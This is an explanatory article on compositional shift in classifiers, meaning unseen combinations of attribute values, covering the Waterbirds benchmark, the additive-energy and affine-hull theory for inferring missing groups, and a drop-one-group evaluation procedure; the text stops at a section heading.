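# Compositional shift in classifiers: testing and training for unseen combinations of attribute values

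## What compositional shift is and how it differs from group imbalance

Compositional shift occurs when a machine-learning model is used on inputs that combine attribute values in ways absent from its training data, although each value appeared there separately. For example, a model trained on waterbirds on water, landbirds on water and landbirds on land faces this shift when it is given a waterbird on land. The problem is hard to avoid because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each have 20 values in total but 1,024 combinations, so a dataset that contains every value may still lack most of the combinations.

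A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples that people have labelled with the right class.

### The Waterbirds grid

Much of the work on this problem uses an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Each image has two attributes, meaning labelled properties that take one of several values: the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). The classifier has to name the bird, so bird type is the target attribute and its two values are the classes. All images that share one value for each attribute form a group, or combination. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on mitigating spurious correlations, lists the number of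 training images in each of the four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds make up 98.4% of the training images with a land background, and waterbirds make up 85.2% of those with a water background, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). But a duck on land is still a waterbird, so background is a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with the class in training but doesn't determine it. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%). The 240 images it gets wrong are all the images in the two small groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

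Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. It goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its class, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way, it reached 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same mix of groups as the training data, and 60.0% on the group where it was least accurate. The network had classified every training image correctly, including those in the small groups, but too little of what it learned from those images carried over to new images from the same groups.

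### The definition

The original Waterbirds dataset has images in all four cells of the grid, so no combination is unseen. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) create an unseen combination by leaving waterbirds on land out of the training set and keeping them in the test set. Their formal definition of compositional shift covers any number of attributes.

Write $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$ for the attribute values of an input $x$. In Waterbirds, $z$ is a pair such as (waterbird, land). The training distribution factors into $p(x,z) = p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$, where $p(z)$ is how common each combination is and $p(x \mid z)$ describes what inputs with that combination look like. The test distribution factors in the same way, into $q(z)\,q(x \mid z)$. The training support $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ is the set of combinations that occur at all in training, and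 $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ is the same thing for the test. Finally, $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ is the Cartesian product of the seen values: every combination that one can form by picking, for each attribute, some value that occurred in training. A compositional shift satisfies two conditions:

1. $p(x \mid z) = q(x \mid z)$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$.
2. $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$, but $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{Z}^{\times}$.

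Under condition 1, the inputs for a given combination have the same distribution in training and test, and only the frequencies of the combinations change. Without this condition, a drop in accuracy could be hard to explain. If the test images of waterbirds on land also came from a different camera or were taken at night, the tester could not tell whether the drop came from the change in frequencies or the change in photography. Nobody can check the condition for a group missing from the training data, because there are no training images to compare with. For that group, the condition is an assumption about how the inputs are produced.

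Condition 1 is also weaker than it may sound, because it does not require a combination to look like the sum of its parts. *Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2018) points out that "old" changes the look of a church and of a shoe in quite different ways, which is compatible with the condition. Whether anyone could work out the look of an old shoe from old churches and new shoes depends on further assumptions about the data.

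Condition 2 requires that at least one test combination be absent from training and that every value in the test combinations appear in training. In the two-by-two grid, exactly six training supports leave a gap of this kind. Four have one empty cell, and two have both cells on a diagonal empty. Emptying a whole row or column removes a value from training altogether (no waterbirds anywhere, say), which violates the second requirement.

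Mahajan and colleagues take the name "compositional shift" from *Causal Triplet* (2023), by Liu, Alahi and colleagues, a benchmark in which a model is given images of a scene before and after an action and has to name the action. The attributes are the action and the object acted on. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, gives an example: the training data show a door opening and a drawer closing, and the test shows a drawer opening.

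The two definitions differ in a way that affects how to read results. For Liu and colleagues, the training and test sets of object–action combinations must be disjoint, so the test consists of nothing but new combinations. Mahajan and colleagues only ask that some test combinations be new, and their Waterbirds test includes all four groups. An average accuracy under the first definition measures performance on unseen combinations alone, whereas under the second it blends them with familiar ones and can look healthy while the new group does badly. (There is also a slip in the notation of *Causal Triplet*. Its formula sets the product of all training actions and objects against the product of all test actions and objects. With identical object sets, those products can be disjoint only if no action appears in both training and test, which would make the task hopeless. The accompanying words,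 about disjoint sets of compositions, give the sensible reading.)

### Rare groups and missing groups

The better-studied problem is group-imbalance shift, in which every combination occurs in training but in different proportions from those at test time. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the training data as the mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g p_g$ and the test data as $\sum_g \beta_g p_g$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of inputs in group $g$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. *ProME* (2026) likewise describes subpopulation shift, the usual name for this family of problems, as one in which the proportions may change even while the distribution within each group stays fixed.

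So group imbalance also meets condition 1, and it differs from compositional shift only in the support. This difference determines whether the standard repair is available.

The repair is importance weighting. Suppose someone wants a classifier for a place where the four Waterbirds groups are equally common. The training data have the wrong proportions, but one can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each image by

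$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ at test time}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in training}}$$

Weighting the images so that each of the four groups accounts for a quarter of the total raises the share of waterbirds on land to 25%. They make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%, so each one gets a weight of $0.25 \div (56/4795) \approx 21.4$. The same calculation gives about 6.5 for landbirds on water, 1.1 for waterbirds on water and 0.34 for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues use the plain inverse of the training share, which makes every weight four times as large but doesn't change the best parameters. In practice they get the same effect by drawing training images from each group with equal probability.

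The 25% share is a choice. In the official Waterbirds test set, waterbirds on land make up 642 of 5,794 images, about 11%, and a weight of 9.5 would match that share.

If the small group shrinks while the others stay the same, each of its remaining images needs a larger weight. With 10 waterbirds on land in training, each needs a weight of about 119 to bring the group up to a quarter of the total weight. With only one, the weight is 1,185, and that image counts as much in the loss as all 3,498 landbirds on land combined. With none, the formula divides by zero, and even a very large weight would not help because there is no image to apply it to.

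The training loss shows the same thing from another side. Mahajan and colleagues split the average loss of a classifier $f$ by group:

$$R(f) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\times}} p(z)\, R(f \mid z)$$

where $R(f \mid z)$ is the average loss within group $z$. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, Waterbirds has 4,739 training images, and the sum becomes

$$R(f) = 0.738\,R(f \mid \text{landbird, land}) + 0.039\,R(f \mid \text{landbird, water}) + 0.223\,R(f \mid \text{waterbird, water}) + 0 \cdot R(f \mid \text{waterbird, land}).$$

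The last term is zero no matter how badly the classifier does on waterbirds on land. The user cares about the same sum with the test shares $q(z)$ in place of $p(z)$, where the last term may count for a quarter of the total.

One possible rule answers "waterbird" whenever the bird is a waterbird. Another does so only when the background is also water. Both rules are right on every image in the three remaining groups, so both have zero training error. They differ only on waterbirds on land, where the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Even one such image in training would raise the second rule's error above zero. Without any, fit to the data can't settle the choice between the rules, so it has to depend on the design of the model, the training procedure, or an explicit assumption about how attributes combine.

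In practice, the line between rare and missing combinations is less sharp than the formal definitions suggest. A group with one training image formally counts as rare, but a single photograph of a waterbird on land is a poor sample of all such birds. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) examined 12 image datasets and found that many combinations had only a few samples in the entire dataset, and that accuracy declined gradually as combinations became scarcer. Still, if a group has a few images, one can check how much a given method helps and collect more images if it doesn't help enough. Methods that give more weight to a group's training examples cannot work when the group has none.

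### New attribute values and perfect correlation

Compositional shift is easily confused with a problem that sounds harder, in which the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training, such as a desert background in bird photos. The confusion comes partly from terminology. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic classification of subpopulation shifts, and one of its four types overlaps with both problems.

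They treat each input as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class (the bird itself), together with attributes $a$, which do not (the background). Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor, the evidence from the bird, stays the same between training and test. *Spurious correlations*, where an attribute value goes with a class in training but not in the test, distort the middle factor. *Attribute imbalance*, where some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, distorts the same factor in a different way. *Class imbalance*, where some classes are much rarer than others, distorts the last factor. A dataset can have several of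 these problems at once, and Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as having all three.

Their fourth type is *attribute generalization*, where $p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute value $a$ that occurs at test time. They describe it as covering attributes that are "totally missing" from training. But the formula is conditional on the class $y$, so it also covers compositional shift, where a value is missing for one class and plentiful for another. With the 56 images removed, the probability of a land background given a waterbird is zero, although the training set still has 3,498 land backgrounds.

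Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets and concluded that existing methods make progress on spurious correlations and class imbalance but none on attribute generalization. They classify three of the datasets as having attribute generalization shifts. In one, the test images have backgrounds unlike any in training. In another, the test classes contain subtypes that were absent from training, as if a model trained on some breeds of dog were tested on others. Only the third, an image collection called NICO++, has unseen combinations of values that each appear in training. The finding is discouraging for compositional shift, but two of the three datasets behind it test a different problem.

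New combinations of familiar values are not necessarily easier for a classifier than new values. Liu and colleagues tested both on simulated images with a single object. They call the problem of new values systematic shift, in which the test objects belong to classes absent from training. A standard network named the action correctly about 95% of the time on ordinary test data, 48% on unseen object classes, and 36% on unseen combinations of familiar objects and actions. The last two results varied a lot (by 8 and 13 points either way), so their order is not firm, but there is no sign that familiar parts helped. A follow-up test suggests why. The researchers froze the network's internal representation of the action and trained a second classifier to name the object from it, which it did with 87% accuracy. The representation of the action evidently contained information about the object as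 well. A familiar object therefore steers the network towards the actions that accompanied it in training, which are always wrong in this test, while an unfamiliar object gives no such definite hint.

Perfect correlation, by contrast, fits the definition. The class and the spurious attribute always go together in training, so landbirds appear only on land and waterbirds only on water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining* describes such training sets as having a complete correlation, with no data from the minority groups. Both bird classes and both backgrounds still occur, so both conditions can hold. This case is one of the two diagonal gaps in the grid.

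When only the waterbirds on land are missing, the 184 landbirds on water are enough to show that a water background does not make a bird a waterbird, and a rule that uses only the background gets all of them wrong. Removing those landbirds too is an extreme case, because the labels "waterbird" and "water background" then pick out exactly the same images. The background-only rule becomes perfect on the training data, as is the rule that looks at the bird. A person who knows what "waterbird" means can still tell which rule is right, but the images and labels alone are not enough to determine it.

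### Predicting one attribute or the whole pair

Compositional zero-shot learning, an older line of research, also deals with missing combinations, but its task is to recognise an attribute and an object together, such as "sliced banana", when no training image shows that pair ("zero-shot" means without examples). In Nagarajan and Grauman's version, the seen and unseen pairs do not overlap, but every attribute and every object in an unseen pair occurs in some seen pair. Their guiding example is a system trained on images of a sliced orange, a sliced banana and a rotten banana that has to recognise a rotten orange. The training support in this example is a two-by-two grid with one empty cell.

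In compositional zero-shot learning, the classifier has to name the missing combination itself. A classifier with one output for each pair in the training data has no output for "rotten orange", so it cannot give the right answer, and the designer has to build a way to assemble new outputs from old parts. In the usual compositional-shift task, the classifier only has to name one attribute. It has an output for "waterbird", which it has used correctly many times, and it may well label a waterbird on land correctly. If it mislabels the bird, the wrong answer will look the same as a correct one.

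Naming one attribute is also easier than naming the pair. A system that mistakes a waterbird on land for a waterbird on water gets the pair wrong but still identifies the bird correctly. Any system that assigns probabilities to pairs can name a single attribute by adding up the probabilities of all pairs that share each value. For example, the probability of "waterbird" is the probability of "waterbird on land" plus that of "waterbird on water". Mahajan and colleagues get their class predictions this way.

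Both lines of work exist because complete grids are hard to collect. Nagarajan and Grauman call it "unrealistic and not scalable" to expect that training will show an attribute with every possible object. NICO++ is a modest example, with 60 object classes in 6 contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water), which makes 360 combinations. Yang and colleagues wanted 25 validation images and 50 test images for each combination, so they left those with fewer than 75 images in total out of training, which kept 337 of the 360. The gaps are thus partly due to their decision, but also to a real shortage of images for those combinations.

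In larger datasets, most of the grid is empty even if no one chooses to leave combinations out. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) uses C-GQA, a dataset with 278,362 possible attribute-object pairs and 26,920 training images. Even if every image showed a different pair, the images would cover fewer than one pair in ten. Some of the possible pairs don't make sense, and evaluations on the full list include a step that filters out implausible ones.

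## Checking whether a missing combination can be inferred from the seen ones

If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, a rule that uses only the bird and a rule that also requires water fit the data equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how attributes shape an input. More generally, Dong and Ma (2022) point out in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the training support unless one restricts how the data may change.

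Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, show that without such an assumption, even a network capable of the task can fail on unseen combinations. They trained networks to draw images of two small shapes from a list of each shape's position, form, size and colour. In every training image, one shape kept a fixed base configuration while the other varied freely, so the training set covered every setting of each shape but few pairings. An ordinary network reached an R² of 0.948 on the familiar pairings (1 is perfect, and always answering with the average scores about 0), but −0.5 over all pairings. A second network, which had the rule for overlaying the two shapes built in, reached 0.951 over all pairings from the same kind of training set. The ordinary network was capable of the task, since it scored 0.931 when the training pairings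 were random.

### The additive energy assumption

For classifiers, Mahajan and colleagues assume that the inputs of each combination follow an additive energy distribution:

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{N(z)} \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\right)$$

Each energy $E_i(x, z_i)$ is a number that is low when the input $x$ fits the value $z_i$ of attribute $i$. The constant $N(z)$ makes the probabilities for each combination add up to one. In Waterbirds, the formula becomes

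$$\log p(x \mid \text{bird}, \text{background}) = -E_1(x, \text{bird}) - E_2(x, \text{background}) - \log N(\text{bird}, \text{background}).$$

No term depends on the image, the bird and the background all at once. Subtracting the formula for landbirds from the one for waterbirds on the same background cancels the background energy $E_2$. The difference measures how strongly an image favours "waterbird" over "landbird". Under the assumption, it is the same for both backgrounds, apart from a constant that does not depend on the image.

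Otherwise the assumption is permissive. An energy can be any function of the whole image, including a deep network, as long as $N(z)$ is finite. Every possible input must also have some probability, however small, under every combination. Much of the guarantee depends on this condition.

### Adding log-probabilities and adding pixels

Earlier guarantees also assume a sum, but of different terms. Dong and Ma study functions of the form $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ is an arbitrary function of one feature or group of features. They prove that such functions extrapolate to new combinations of features when each feature's own distribution stays roughly the same. The proof requires a well-conditioned covariance, which roughly means that no feature is almost determined by the others in the training data.

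In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study decoders, which are functions that turn a list of hidden factors into an image. Their decoder adds together separate images, one for each block of factors. After training on pictures of two balls that are never both high, it can draw them both high. It needs no attribute labels, but their theorem doesn't cover discrete factors, such as bird type, or the masks that many object-based image models use to assign pixels to objects.

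Wiedemer and colleagues allow more general interactions, $f(z) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \ldots, \varphi_K(z_K))$, where each $\varphi_k$ produces one component and $C$ combines them. The price is that the learner has to know $C$. The training data must also reveal each component fully. If two shapes always sit in nearly the same place, the front one keeps covering the back one, and no network can learn what the hidden part looks like. (These proofs use derivatives, which may limit their reach. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), image generators with continuous training objectives handled unseen combinations, whereas one that predicted discrete codes did not, and the derivative arguments do not directly apply to it.)

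Additive energies suit attributes that describe the same object. For a red square, one term scores the colour and another scores the shape, and an image is likely only if it matches both. An additive decoder can't produce a red square by adding a picture of "red" to a picture of "square". It also produces exactly one image for each setting of the factors, whereas an energy distribution can cover all the different photographs of waterbirds on land.

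### The discrete affine hull

Under the additive energy assumption, a simple calculation shows which missing combinations the seen ones determine. First write each combination as a one-hot code, with a 1 for each value it has and a 0 for every other value. If the four positions stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land, a landbird on land is $[0,1,0,1]$. The discrete affine hull of the training support contains every combination whose code $\sigma(z')$ is a weighted sum of seen codes, with weights that add up to one:

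$$\sigma(z') = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \alpha_z\, \sigma(z), \qquad \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \alpha_z = 1$$

The weights may be negative. For the missing waterbirds on land, the sum is

$$\underbrace{[0,1,0,1]}_{\text{landbird, land}} - \underbrace{[0,1,1,0]}_{\text{landbird, water}} + \underbrace{[1,0,1,0]}_{\text{waterbird, water}} = \underbrace{[1,0,0,1]}_{\text{waterbird, land}}$$

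Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model of the additive form matches the true distribution of every seen combination, it also matches the true distribution of every combination in the hull. On a seen combination $z$, the model's total energy must equal the true total energy plus some constant $C(z)$, since otherwise the two distributions would differ. The total energy of a missing combination is a weighted sum of the seen totals, with the same weights $\alpha_z$ that produce its code from the seen codes. The model's total is therefore off by the constant $\sum_z \alpha_z C(z)$, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

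In Waterbirds, the result amounts to

$$p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{landbird, land})\; p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird, water})}$$

This differs from averaging the seen groups, which would only give a blend of familiar images. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four round Gaussian clouds of points, centred on $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the last of which is missing from training. Combining the three seen clouds by the formula gives a new cloud centred on $(-1,1) + (1,-1) - (1,1) = (-1,-1)$, which is the centre of the missing cloud.

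But if the missing cloud were centred on $(5,5)$, the three training clouds would be the same and the formula would still give $(-1,-1)$. In a two-by-two grid with one gap, the training data can never refute the assumption, because any three distributions that are positive everywhere fit the additive form. The two background energies can be chosen to match the two landbird groups, and the waterbird energy can then be chosen to match the third group.

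The theorem also requires the model to fit the seen groups exactly. A real model makes errors in the three log-probabilities, and these carry over to the missing group with the same weights as the codes. An error on landbirds on water, which have only 184 training images, therefore counts as much as an equal error on landbirds on land, which have 3,498.

### A check for two attributes

With two attributes, a drawing can replace the algebra. It has a dot for every value of each attribute, and a line between two values if at least one training input has both. A missing pair is in the hull exactly when a path of lines connects its two values.

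In Waterbirds, the path from "waterbird" to "land" runs through "water" and "landbird". Its three lines are the three seen groups. When these groups are given weights of +1, −1 and +1 in order along the path, "water" and "landbird" cancel, which leaves a waterbird on land. Longer paths work the same way, but each extra line adds another group's error. Mahajan and colleagues prove the equivalent result with a graph whose dots are the seen combinations. They note that Dong and Ma had already used a connectivity condition for discrete additive functions.

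The following three-by-three grid has four seen combinations:

| | Second attribute: 1 | Second attribute: 2 | Second attribute: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First attribute: 1** | seen | seen | not recoverable |
| **First attribute: 2** | seen | recoverable | not recoverable |
| **First attribute: 3** | not recoverable | not recoverable | seen |

Values 1 and 2 of both attributes form one connected piece, and value 3 of both attributes forms another. Of the five missing combinations, only (2,2) has both values in the same piece, so it can be inferred as (2,1) − (1,1) + (1,2).

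For the other four, the data leave the answer open even if the additive assumption is true. Take a model that fits all four seen combinations perfectly. Add some function $a(x)$ to its energy for value 3 of the first attribute, and subtract the same function from its energy for value 3 of the second. The two changes cancel for (3,3), and they don't affect the other seen combinations, so the fit is still perfect. But the energy of (3,1) has gone up by $a(x)$, and the model now describes that combination differently. Mahajan and colleagues use this argument to prove that nothing guarantees extrapolation beyond the hull. (They choose the function so that the unseen combination gets a flat distribution. A flat distribution over an unbounded space cannot add up to one, but many other choices make the same point.)

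Longer training doesn't help in such a case. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), which studies networks that learn additive relations in artificial worlds, separates two causes of poor results on new combinations. In one, the data determine the answer but the network is still learning it. In the other, conflicting solutions remain even after the network has met every training constraint. A tester can see from the drawing which of the two is possible and which examples to collect. In the grid above, examples of any one of the four unrecoverable combinations would join the two pieces and bring the whole grid into the hull, but examples of (2,2) would leave those four unrecoverable.

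NICO++, with 60 object classes and 6 contexts, passes the check. Every class and every context occurs in its training data, so if the graph fell into two pieces, each would contain at least one class and one context. At least 64 of the 360 combinations would then be missing, but only 23 are, so the graph is connected and every missing combination is in the hull. NICO++ also has far more seen combinations than a connected graph requires, so one can test the additive assumption by hiding a seen combination that the others still determine, predicting it, and comparing the prediction with the real images.

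### Why a diagonal recovers nothing

Waterbirds-100% is at the other extreme. In this variant of the dataset, all training waterbirds are on water and all training landbirds are on land. The graph has two lines and two separate pieces. Neither missing group has both its values in the same piece, so neither is in the hull.

Suppose a model wrongly uses the background evidence to classify the bird and the bird evidence to classify the background. For a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, it adds the same two energies as the correct model, with their roles swapped. It therefore fits the training data perfectly, and the labels can't reveal the swap. But the images it treats as a waterbird on land actually show a landbird on water.

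Adding either of the two missing groups would connect the graph and bring the other one into the hull. In the dropped-group version of Waterbirds, the 184 landbirds on water connect the graph. When each attribute has $d$ values and only the diagonal combinations are seen, the graph has $d$ separate pieces, and connecting them takes at least $d - 1$ further combinations.

### Three or more attributes

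With more than two attributes, a connected graph of values does not guarantee that every missing combination can be inferred. Suppose there are three attributes with values 0 and 1, and the seen combinations are 000, 011, 100 and 111. The graph is connected because each value of the first attribute occurs with every value of the other two. But the second and third attributes are equal in every seen combination, and they remain equal in any weighted sum of the seen codes, so no such sum gives the code for 001.

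A reliable check is to stack the one-hot codes of the seen combinations as the rows of a matrix, add the code of the missing combination as another row, and see whether the rank goes up. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank stays the same, the missing combination is in the hull. The weights always add up to one because every code contains exactly $m$ ones, so this doesn't need a separate check.

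Determining the entire grid for $m$ attributes with $d$ values each takes at least $1 + m(d-1)$ combinations, and that many are enough if they are well chosen. The simplest choice is a base combination plus every combination that differs from it in exactly one attribute. Ten attributes with two values each then need 11 of the 1,024 combinations, and ten attributes with ten values each need 91 of ten billion. But so small a set can magnify errors. To infer a combination that differs from the base in all ten attributes, one adds up the ten combinations that each make one of those changes and subtracts the base nine times, so any error in modelling the base group is multiplied by nine.

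Mahajan and colleagues also ask what happens if nobody picks the combinations. They prove that if one draws at least

$$2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

combinations uniformly at random, with repeats allowed and $d$ sufficiently large, the hull covers the whole grid with probability above $1 - 1/c$. For $m = d = c = 10$, this comes to about 2,460 draws for a probability above 90%. (The appendix proves a slightly different bound, $2cd(m + 1 + \ln d)$, which gives about 2,660.) That is still a tiny fraction of ten billion.

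The bound can be useless on small grids. For two attributes with 60 values each and $c = 10$, it requires about 7,300 draws from a grid of 3,600 cells. Far fewer are enough. With two attributes, the most likely failure is that some value never appears, and after 425 draws the expected number of absent values among the 120 is already below 0.1. More importantly, combinations in real datasets aren't drawn uniformly. Values that occur together in the world also occur together in the data, so the training support tends towards a diagonal. A tester who has the list of seen combinations should run the rank check on it instead of relying on the bound.

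### When the assumption fails

Being in the hull helps only if the additive assumption describes the data well. The assumption can fail when attributes change each other's appearance. Age looks different on churches and shoes, for example, so an energy for "old" trained only on weathered stone will be of little use on shoes.

Formally, the distribution can still have the additive form, because an energy can be any function of the image. The energy for "old" could contain one rule for images that show churches and another for images that show shoes. But the model would have to learn the rule for shoes from training data in which every old object is a church. In theory it can, because under the condition on probabilities, "old church" gives every image some probability, including images that look like shoes, and these tiny probabilities determine the missing rule. In a real sample of church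 photographs, no image looks like a shoe, so the rule for shoes depends on how the network happens to generalise.

The same gap exists in Waterbirds, where no photograph with a water background looks like a forest, but it is narrower because the images are composites. A bird's appearance doesn't depend on what is behind it, so a network that recognises a duck on a lake can use the same features in a forest. This is less certain in natural photographs, because a swimming duck and a walking duck differ in posture and in which parts are visible. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weaker evidence for the additive assumption than success on natural photographs would be.

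Other assumptions can allow for some interactions. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) treats an interaction as a reusable module. A model can handle a peacock eating rice if it has already learned how a beak and rice interact, for example from a chicken eating rice. The hard part is recognizing that the two cases share a module.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) addresses numerical predictions, such as the combined effect of two drugs when the data cover only one drug at a time. The method assumes that random variation enters inside the nonlinear function that creates the interaction. The spread of outcomes under a single drug therefore gives information about how the function behaves at the higher levels two drugs would reach together. The proof requires the interaction part to rise or fall steadily with the random variation, and the neural-network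 implementation doesn't enforce all the conditions. Because the method predicts a number from known inputs, it doesn't directly solve the problem of unseen combinations for an image classifier.

### What prior knowledge can add

The hull describes what the labelled training data determine on their own. In practice, most image classifiers start from a network that someone has already trained on a large general collection, and such a network may have learned to tell birds from backgrounds before it sees the first Waterbirds image. (Linear structure in its features can also help.)

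*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Waterbirds-100%. After ordinary training, ConvNeXt-tiny, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, had a worst-group accuracy of 39.6%. A rule that used only the background would score 0% on the two missing groups, so the network evidently used the bird to some extent, although the bird and the background predicted the training labels equally well.

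They then added a component that masks most positions in the network's internal feature maps, so that the network has to classify each image from a small part of it. In the versions they tested, training reduced the share of active positions to 25% or 35%. They trained the component on class labels alone, without marking where the bird is. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 73.6% and 78.1%, depending on the settings. On the usual version of Waterbirds, which has a few images in the small groups, the plain network reached 81.6% and the best masked one 92.7%.

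These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because pretraining and masking both add information that the training labels lack. Masking favours evidence concentrated in a small area, which suits a task where the class is a compact bird and the spurious attribute is the broad landscape behind it. If these roles were swapped, the same preference could make the classifier worse.

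## Turning a spurious-correlation dataset into a test of unseen combinations

The rank check shows which missing combinations the training data determine, but not how well a trained classifier will do on them. Measuring that requires a dataset in which some combination is absent from training but common enough in the test set to give a reliable score. Few datasets have this property, so researchers usually make one by deleting part of an existing spurious-correlation dataset.

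### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from two existing collections. CUB has 11,788 photographs of birds, each with a species label and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. Places has photographs of many kinds of location. They combined the two as follows:

1. They sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) became waterbirds, and all other species became landbirds.
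2. They kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs. They set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which one uses to choose settings such as the learning rate.
3. They cut each bird out of its photograph along the mask.
4. They pasted it onto a scene from Places. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.
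5. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got a matching background and 5% got the other one. In the validation and test sets, half of each class got each background.

The last step gave the validation and test groups these sizes:

| Group | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 133 | 642 |
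| Waterbirds on water | 133 | 642 |

Land and water are equally common within each class, but landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1.

The even split gives the rare groups enough test images. At the training ratio of 95 to 5, the test set would have only about 64 waterbirds on land, and each mistake would change that group's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The even split raises the number to 642, which reduces the effect of each mistake to 0.16 points. Sagawa and colleagues could split the images evenly only because they chose the backgrounds. They also warn that the even split makes tuning easier than in practice, where a validation set usually has the same skew as the training data.

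A dataset like this has most of what a test of compositional shift needs. Every image is labeled for both attributes, so one can find every member of a group and delete it from the training set. The shortcut is known, so one can predict which mistakes a classifier that relies on it would make. The test set includes every group, so it can still measure performance on the deleted one.

The standard split can't test unseen combinations because every group is also in the training set. A method may do well on it because of the 56 waterbirds on land, for instance by giving them extra weight, so its score doesn't measure how well it would do without them.

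### Dropping one group at a time

Mahajan and colleagues get around this with a simple procedure:

1. Pick a group.
2. Delete its members from the training set and the validation set.
3. Leave the test set alone.
4. Train and tune on what remains, then measure the accuracy on every group in the test set.
5. Put the group back and repeat with the next one, until each group has had its turn.

A dataset thus gives one version per group, all with the same test set. Waterbirds has four groups and so four versions. In each version, the three remaining groups form a connected graph, so the missing group is in their discrete affine hull.

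The versions are less alike than the procedure suggests:

| Group removed | Training images left | Validation images left | Side effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1,297 | 732 | All birds on land are waterbirds |
| Landbirds on water | 4,611 | 733 | All birds on water are waterbirds |
| Waterbirds on land | 4,739 | 1,066 | All birds on land are landbirds |
| Waterbirds on water | 3,738 | 1,066 | All birds on water are landbirds |

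Removing either of the small groups makes the original shortcut more reliable and changes little else. Removing a large group does much more. Without the landbirds on land, the training set loses 73% of its images, and the share of waterbirds rises from 23% to 86%. Without the waterbirds on water, only 56 waterbirds remain among 3,738 images. If a classifier does badly in one of these two versions, the missing combination may be to blame, but so may the shortage of data or the lopsided classes. An average over all four versions blends these causes, so it pays to look at each version separately. (Mahajan and colleagues report both.)

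### Why the validation set has to lose the group too

The unseen group also has to be removed from the validation set. Classifiers don't train on validation images, but the tester uses them to choose which classifier to keep. Mahajan and colleagues train each method with five random choices of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They keep the classifier with the best group-balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracies on the individual groups, on the validation set. If the 133 waterbirds on land stayed in, they would make up a quarter of that score, as much as the 467 landbirds on land. The search would then favour settings that happen to work on the supposedly unseen group.

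Another, more practical objection is that anyone who has 133 labelled waterbirds on land has more than twice as many as the standard training set contains, and could train on some of them. Their problem is then a rare group, and the usual methods for rare groups apply.

Once the group is removed, the validation score contains no information about it and can't help in choosing settings that work for it. A user whose data has a real gap is in the same position.

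### The other adapted datasets

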